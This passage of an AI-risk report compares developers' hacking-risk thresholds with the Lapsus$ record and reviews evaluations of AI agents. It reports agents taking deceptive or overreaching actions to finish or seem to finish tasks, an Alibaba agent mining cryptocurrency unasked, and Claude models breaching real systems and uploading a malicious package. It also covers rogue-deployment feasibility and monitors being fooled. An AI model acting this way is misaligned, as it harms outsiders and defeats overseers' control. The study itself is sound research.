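Microsoft's policy does not define "low-skilled," though a model's risk level can depend on whether an attacker fits that term. Security companies called Lapsus$ unsophisticated, but the Board praised its creativity. If Lapsus$ counts as low-skilled, a model that gave such a group meaningful help with finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities would reach Microsoft's Critical level. If the group counts as medium-skilled, the same help would reach only High, and only if it led to highly disruptive or destructive attacks.

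The attacker Amazon describes is closer to Lapsus$. This attacker understands hacking as well as an undergraduate does, and a self-taught member of Lapsus$ could easily have known as much. But Amazon's threshold also requires the discovery of new vulnerabilities, and Lapsus$ did a great deal of damage without discovering any. A model could therefore help a group repeat those attacks without reaching the threshold.

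Meta's 2025 policy concerned break-ins to corporate networks that follow best practice, such as installing every update and using multi-factor authentication. Lapsus$ often got past multi-factor authentication. But every software flaw that researchers saw the group exploit already had a fix, so at least some of its victims had not installed every update. An AI agent that repeated those intrusions might not meet Meta's condition, even if it did as much harm as Lapsus$ did.

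OpenAI's Tier 2 fits best. A group of eight to ten people is plausibly a "small organization", and an agent that did all the group's work would be automating attacks from start to finish. It is still unclear whether a company that spent heavily on security but relied on text-message codes is a "reasonably hardened" target. Google DeepMind's threshold would apply to any group whose attacks caused enough additional harm, but the company does not define "severe" numerically.

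### Why years of experience are a poor measure

The UK AI Security Institute grades hacking tasks by how much expertise a person would need to complete them. The lowest level is a technical non-expert, such as a software developer who knows little about security. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, and a practitioner has three to ten. An expert has long experience in several areas of security. Two higher levels cover state hackers, one for moderately resourced states and one for well-resourced states.

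This scale is more precise than "medium-skilled", but self-taught teenagers are hard to place on it. A 17-year-old with no professional experience would rank no higher than a technical non-expert. But if they began breaking into networks at 11, as one Lapsus$ member claimed, counting those years would make them a practitioner.

Professional experience also tends to be broad, because employers and courses expect people to learn the basics of many subjects. A teenager who has spent years persuading phone companies to hand over numbers may never have studied cryptography, and so could outperform a professional at one task but fail an apprentice-level task in another area.

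The mismatch matters less if developers apply the scale to tasks instead of people, as the Institute does. Someone who knows the details of an intrusion could grade each step separately, and the hardest technical step would show how capable an agent needed to be for that step. But security experience is a poor measure of how hard it is to deceive a help desk, so developers would need a different one for that.

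### Replacing a cut-off with probabilities

Jackson and colleagues object that existing thresholds divide models into dangerous and safe at a single point. They also think companies focus too much on new kinds of attack. Five of the policies they compared treat zero-days as an important sign of risk, while common methods that AI could make cheaper or more frequent get less attention.

Their alternative is the Bayesian network, a diagram of connected factors and their probabilities. For phishing, the factors include how convincing the messages are, how well the attacker chooses targets, how many messages go out and how defenders respond. The developer would base the probabilities on tests, past incidents and expert opinion.

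A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a test result would change the estimate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can deceive a help desk. It estimates that an attack would have a 10% chance of success with this ability and a 1% chance without it, which makes the overall chance of success 5.5%. The model then passes a test that models with this ability pass 80% of the time and models without it pass 20% of the time. The chance that the model has the ability rises to 80%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 8.2%. With a yes-or-no threshold, the developer might have treated the test as either decisive or irrelevant.

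Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree, and that someone would have to keep updating the network. They also point out that society can't calculate how much risk it should tolerate.

They suggest checking whether a network would have predicted later incidents. Amateur cases could be used for this. For example, a developer could build a network from what people knew in mid-2021 and check whether it gave a group like Lapsus$ a realistic chance of breaching large companies. If it didn't, the developer might have left out something important, such as outsourced customer support. However, one group's success could not show that a particular probability was right.

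### A common minimum for all developers

Anterola and colleagues want every developer to adopt the same minimum threshold, so that none gains an advantage by choosing a weaker one. They convert different policies into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, this is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. They subtract the harm expected without AI to find how much the model adds, then adjust that amount for how widely the model is available.

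For the world without AI, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate from early 2026 that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on security but not stolen intellectual property or damage to reputations. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, about 3% of the estimate, as a lower bound because many victims don't report crimes and the FBI doesn't cover the whole world.

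In Anterola and colleagues' example, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. This figure scales with the starting estimate, so it would be about $13.6 billion at the bottom of that estimate's range and $136 billion at the top. About 73% of the added harm comes from the two least skilled types of attacker, through crimes such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs and adjusted them to add up to $500 billion, so the 73% share reflects their assumptions and is not a strong reason for policies to focus on amateurs. They also assumed that AI does not help defenders. Even if better defences cancelled all the added harm from unskilled attackers, about $18 billion would remain.

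The proposed minimum, which does not depend on these sums, would require a developer to add safeguards once its model could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network using a fixed amount of computing. Higher levels would cover finding vulnerabilities and attacking well-defended targets. Outsiders could check a developer's claim by running the same test, whereas claims based on a phrase like "meaningful uplift" are hard to check.

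Anterola and colleagues don't want the result to depend on one lucky run, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they specify, this happens after even one success, so a single complete run would trigger the safeguards. The chance of that depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of completing at least one of ten runs, but a 92% chance with fifty. The developer would have to fix the number in advance, as the proposal requires, and a regulator would need to make sure it wasn't too small.

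The simulated attack also begins from a fixed point of entry, which makes results comparable but leaves out the deception that Lapsus$ used to get in. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model can deceive people, for example over the phone, and a model that fails it could still be very useful to a group that needs help with deception.

### Skill, outcome or increase in harm

A threshold based on skill is the easiest to test before release, because a developer can give its model tasks and compare the results with people's. Documented cases can show that such a threshold is too high, but they are less useful for deciding exactly where to set it, because the records leave out many of a group's abilities.

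Documented intrusions provide better evidence about outcomes than about the intruders' skill. The intrusion at Transport for London cost tens of millions of pounds. A developer could define a threshold by damage of that kind without deciding whether the people responsible were "low-skilled". It would still need to test its model for the skills involved, because it can't cause such damage to find out whether the model is capable of it.

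How much harm counts as severe is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI's legal framework defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. No well-documented amateur intrusion comes close to either threshold, so a developer could reasonably conclude that these crimes are serious but not catastrophic. But about thirty intrusions as costly as the one at Transport for London would together do around $1 billion of damage, and none of them would meet the single-incident definition. That is a weakness in the definition when the concern is an agent that can attack many organisations at once.

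A threshold based on the increase in harm comes closest to what a developer needs to know, which is how much more harm would occur if it released the model. It is also the hardest threshold to support with past cases. The formula that Anterola and colleagues use includes the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from a success. Court records can help estimate only the last of these, because most failures go unrecorded.

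Documented intrusions can also help developers compare what attackers could do with and without a model. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. OpenAI's hacking thresholds have no equivalent baseline. The Lapsus$ attacks of 2021 and 2022 could provide one, since a developer could ask how much more a similar group could do with the developer's model.

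## How AI agents compare, in tests and in real incidents

A developer that took Lapsus$ as its baseline would have to find out which of the group's abilities an AI agent already has. In tests from 2026, the best agents attack networks with more technical skill than the Lapsus$ intrusions seem to have required. There is much less evidence that agents can get paid, obtain AI chips or survive an effort to shut them down.

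### Technical intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours to complete. Anterola and colleagues propose The Last Ones as a common minimum test for all developers.

The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on a budget of 10 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 steps on the same budget and about 16 on 100 million tokens. Using a larger budget takes no extra skill, so an amateur with money to spend could get more out of a model than a low-budget test would suggest.

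Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the whole attack, completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts. It succeeded 73% of the time on single exercises that AISI grades as expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025. Stringing many steps together was evidently harder for it than completing any one step.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A later version of Mythos Preview completed it six times, but the difference could be luck. If the two versions were equally able, the later one would do at least that much better nearly one time in five. But the later version also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, which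 makes a real improvement more likely.

Both ranges simulate small, undefended networks. Anterola and colleagues treat The Last Ones as the best public proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack, but not as an estimate of how often real crimes would succeed.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route to success planted by its designers. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The agents were given a computer connected to the network but no login, and their objective was to gain administrator control over the research systems.

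AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

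GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, RAND's lowest tier, would pay for five GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median cost. The agents also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Lapsus$, by contrast, mostly used well-known tools and software that was already on its victims' systems.

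*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises AISI's long list of caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. The network's computers ran automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

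The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten systems that build up in a real company. That probably made the test harder in one respect, because Lapsus$ found passwords that employees had left in shared documents and chat messages, and a simulated company has few of these. AISI also noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

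Success rates are lower in tests on real products. Irregular, which tests the security risks of AI models, gave two OpenAI models security objectives that required finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the lowest three levels, so the difficulty labels evidently do not match what the models find difficult.

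*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which presents an open set of cyber ranges, found that leading AI systems could complete part of a realistic attack but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". The Zero Energy results came about six months later, from newer models on a different network. The June finding may have been correct at the time, but it no longer describes the best models.

### How long a task an agent can finish

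A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do the same task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest estimates. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. They now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

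AISI produces a similar measure for hacking but requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. At that success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

How much better is unclear, because the two models performed near the upper limit of what the test can measure. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. AISI could calculate a horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because the models succeeded too often without the limit. The expert times are also rough, since AISI measured just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

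A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, because tasks don't become harder for AI at the same rate as they become longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than the headline numbers, but it doesn't account for the growth since March 2025, when the best models' horizons were already past 30 minutes.

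A 27-hour horizon describes performance on tasks with a checkable answer, so it doesn't show that an agent can do whatever an amateur could do in 27 hours. Much of what Lapsus$ did depended on how other people reacted. An agent would also fail half the time on tasks of that length. If an operation needed five such tasks in a row, with no second tries, an agent would finish it about 3% of the time. With 80% reliability on each task, it would finish about 33% of the time. However, METR compares models with skilled people, and an amateur would probably need longer for the same work.

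### Deceiving people

The cyber ranges do not test persuasion, the most important skill in the Lapsus$ record. In the closest direct comparison with people, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, emailed 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked on a link. About 12% of those sent a generic message clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails that the AI system produced with a person's help. With only about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a fairly large difference between the experts and the AI. But the AI system's emails clearly did much better than the generic message, and current models are far more capable than the one tested.

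AI systems have also been persuasive in conversation. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a human or an AI model tried to influence their answers in a live text chat. The model changed more answers than the human persuaders, who earned a bonus for success. It was better at steering people towards both right and wrong answers.

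Help desk staff are harder to persuade than the people in these trials. Quiz-takers have little reason to be suspicious, and clicking on a link is a smaller commitment than resetting a colleague's password. Help desk staff can also ask unexpected questions, or hang up and call the real employee. The trials used text, while many of the best-known amateur intrusions involved phone calls. AI systems may well be able to persuade a help desk by phone, but click rates are weak evidence that they can.

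METR found a different kind of deception in AI companies, where agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. This is evidence about how agents behave towards the people they work for, but it doesn't show that they could persuade a suspicious stranger. METR also found them noticeably weaker at tasks that required modelling an adversary.

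### Earning money

An agent could earn money lawfully as well as through crime, so its ability to do paid work also matters. Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of ability, so general test scores were a poor guide to how useful the models' work was.

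Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. People already pay for this work, so an agent does not have to be as good as an employee to find customers. The models' weaknesses may matter more over time. They tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. METR's 2023 definition of autonomous replication includes noticing that a strategy is failing, and an agent that overrates its work may not notice that it is losing customers.

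An agent needs little money to keep one copy running. At the median cost of the Zero Energy runs, GPT-6.2 Astra uses about $11 of AI services an hour, or $260 a day. Renting two H100 chips at the price Amazon charged before October costs almost the same, about $250 a day. If an agent pulled off one scam like the Twitter hackers', which made $117,000, it could pay for either option for more than a year.

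But the scam needed people to send money, and an agent would also need somewhere to keep it. None of the hacking tests covers these steps.

### Obtaining computing power

The earlier UK results on replication are still some of the few direct tests. Two older models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power. With a real provider, an agent would also have to get past identity and payment checks, which are not a hacking problem.

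The nearest real case happened at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, where researchers were training an agent to carry out long tasks. The agent used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. Alibaba found out after its security systems flagged unusual activity on the training servers.

The agent already had access to the chips, so the case is better evidence that an agent may start misusing resources without instructions than that it could acquire new ones. Mined coins are also not much use to an agent until it can spend them, and for that it would still have to find a provider that would accept it as a customer.

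### Persistence

The most thorough study of persistence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. The four participating companies gave METR access to their models' unedited reasoning and to private information about how staff used and monitored the models.

METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden any such deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going through a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. Arion Kurtaj, by comparison, kept attacking companies after police had twice taken his devices.

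METR's reasons help explain the pattern across all five abilities. Agents were strongest where they could easily check their own progress, as in finding software flaws or recreating an existing program. They could finish some projects of this kind that would take human experts weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An agent learns immediately that a login has failed, but an investigator who has noticed something may wait and watch, so the agent could go on believing that its plan was working.

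Monitoring also helped the companies somewhat. A METR researcher who played a misbehaving AI system inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because monitors could read the models' written reasoning. A monitor that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR's conclusion therefore depends on models continuing to reason in words that a monitor can follow.

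METR describes limits to its study. Companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw without public notice and could remove private information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR says it stands by the conclusions.

The assessment's age is a more serious problem. It covers models from before April 2026, and no AI system had completed The Last Ones by then. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The finding that agents could not sustain a large deployment is the best available evidence about early 2026, but it offers little reassurance about agents in December.

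### Real incidents

Over the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached the systems of real companies or organisations during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, including reusing login details left exposed. Lapsus$ and similar groups had relied heavily on the same kind of weakness.

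OpenAI wrote in August that the breach of Hugging Face did not involve Astra, the unreleased model that it thought might have Critical hacking ability. The breach therefore did not require the model that worried OpenAI most. The breach is strong evidence that an agent can get into a real company, but agents were already known to be good at gaining access, which is only part of what the amateur groups did. It does not show that the models could have earned money or kept running after OpenAI acted.

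Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where others could have downloaded it.

Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, even allowing for the misleading instructions, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that they tried to hide their actions. The models were doing what their testers had asked, but on real systems, so the incidents are poor evidence about whether an agent would seek money or lasting access for itself. They do show that an agent can harm outsiders without anyone, including the agent, having chosen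 a real victim. The amateur record contains no similar case, since the teenagers knew that the companies they attacked were real.

In August, AISI disclosed an incident separate from Anthropic's four, so the companies that build the models are not the only ones that make mistakes in setting up tests.

These cases don't give a success rate, because the number of similar tests that ended without incident is not public. Developers keep records of their tests, so they could publish how many times an agent had a chance to reach a real system, how often it tried and how often it succeeded. Those figures would be better evidence than anything available about human amateurs, because nobody can count the teenagers who tried to breach a company and gave up.

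Crime figures rose later than test results did. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November 24 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. People directed these attacks. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and that the tools gave attackers no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed.

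### What the tests omit

The most important omission from the tests is live defenders. Nobody responds to alerts in The Last Ones or Zero Energy, whereas defenders removed the intruders from the jewellery retailer and Transport for London.

If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing and removing an intruder, GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would have about an 11% chance of finishing undisturbed. The chance would be about 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and about 76% for its fastest run. The 5% is invented, and real defenders would be more likely to notice some actions than others. But an agent that became faster without becoming more skilled would still do better against defenders who need time to react. A test with no defenders would measure the time saved but not its effect on success.

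Defenders will also use AI, so a fair test would have to include it. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. If a defender's agent crashes a computer, it may stop the business it was protecting, while an attacker loses very little from a crash.

The tests also stop before anybody has to pay. Testers could extend them by having people play the victim, the victim's lawyers and an exchange that freezes funds. But a volunteer playing a company director would not feel the pressure of a real one, so the results would be only a rough guide to what real victims would pay.

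Consequences are even harder to reproduce in a test. A person who breaks into a company risks prison, which deters some people from trying. An agent in a test faces no such risk, and it may behave differently if it suspects that the network is fake. Models have also mistaken real systems for part of an exercise, as in Anthropic's incidents. An agent's behavior in a simulation is therefore uncertain evidence of how it would act outside one, even when its technical skill carries over completely.

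Some differences between tests and real attacks make the agents look less capable than they are. Token limits lower their scores, and performance on The Last Ones was still improving when the 100-million-token budget ran out. AISI's agents also work without the human help that an attacker could give them. A test normally uses one fixed version of a model, while an attacker can switch to a better one the day it comes out.

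### Ability by ability

The amateur record in this table covers things people did at least once, while most of the AI evidence comes from agents operating under conditions that someone had arranged for them.

| Ability | Amateur record | AI evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical intrusion | Breaches of well-defended companies, mostly with known tools and bought or stolen logins | Two models solved Zero Energy in every completed run; models from four companies reached real systems during tests | Reliable success against defenders who respond |
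| Deceiving people | Talked employees and help desks into giving access, often by phone | Emails about as effective as experts' in a small trial; more persuasive than paid people in text chats | Suspicious targets who can check the story |
| Earning money | From nothing to about $12 million in cases that ended in guilty pleas | No model met Epoch AI's employee standard; two reached a contractor's level on one kind of task | Finding someone to pay, collecting the money and keeping it |
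| Obtaining computing power | $3.5 million of cloud services by fraud; large botnets unsuited to big AI models | Alibaba's agent misused chips it already had | Getting new AI chips from a provider that checks its customers |
| Persistence | Usually days in one network; Lapsus$ lasted about a year and Kurtaj resumed after two arrests | METR judged small rogue deployments plausible in early 2026, but not highly robust ones | Replacing machines and accounts faster than others can shut them down |
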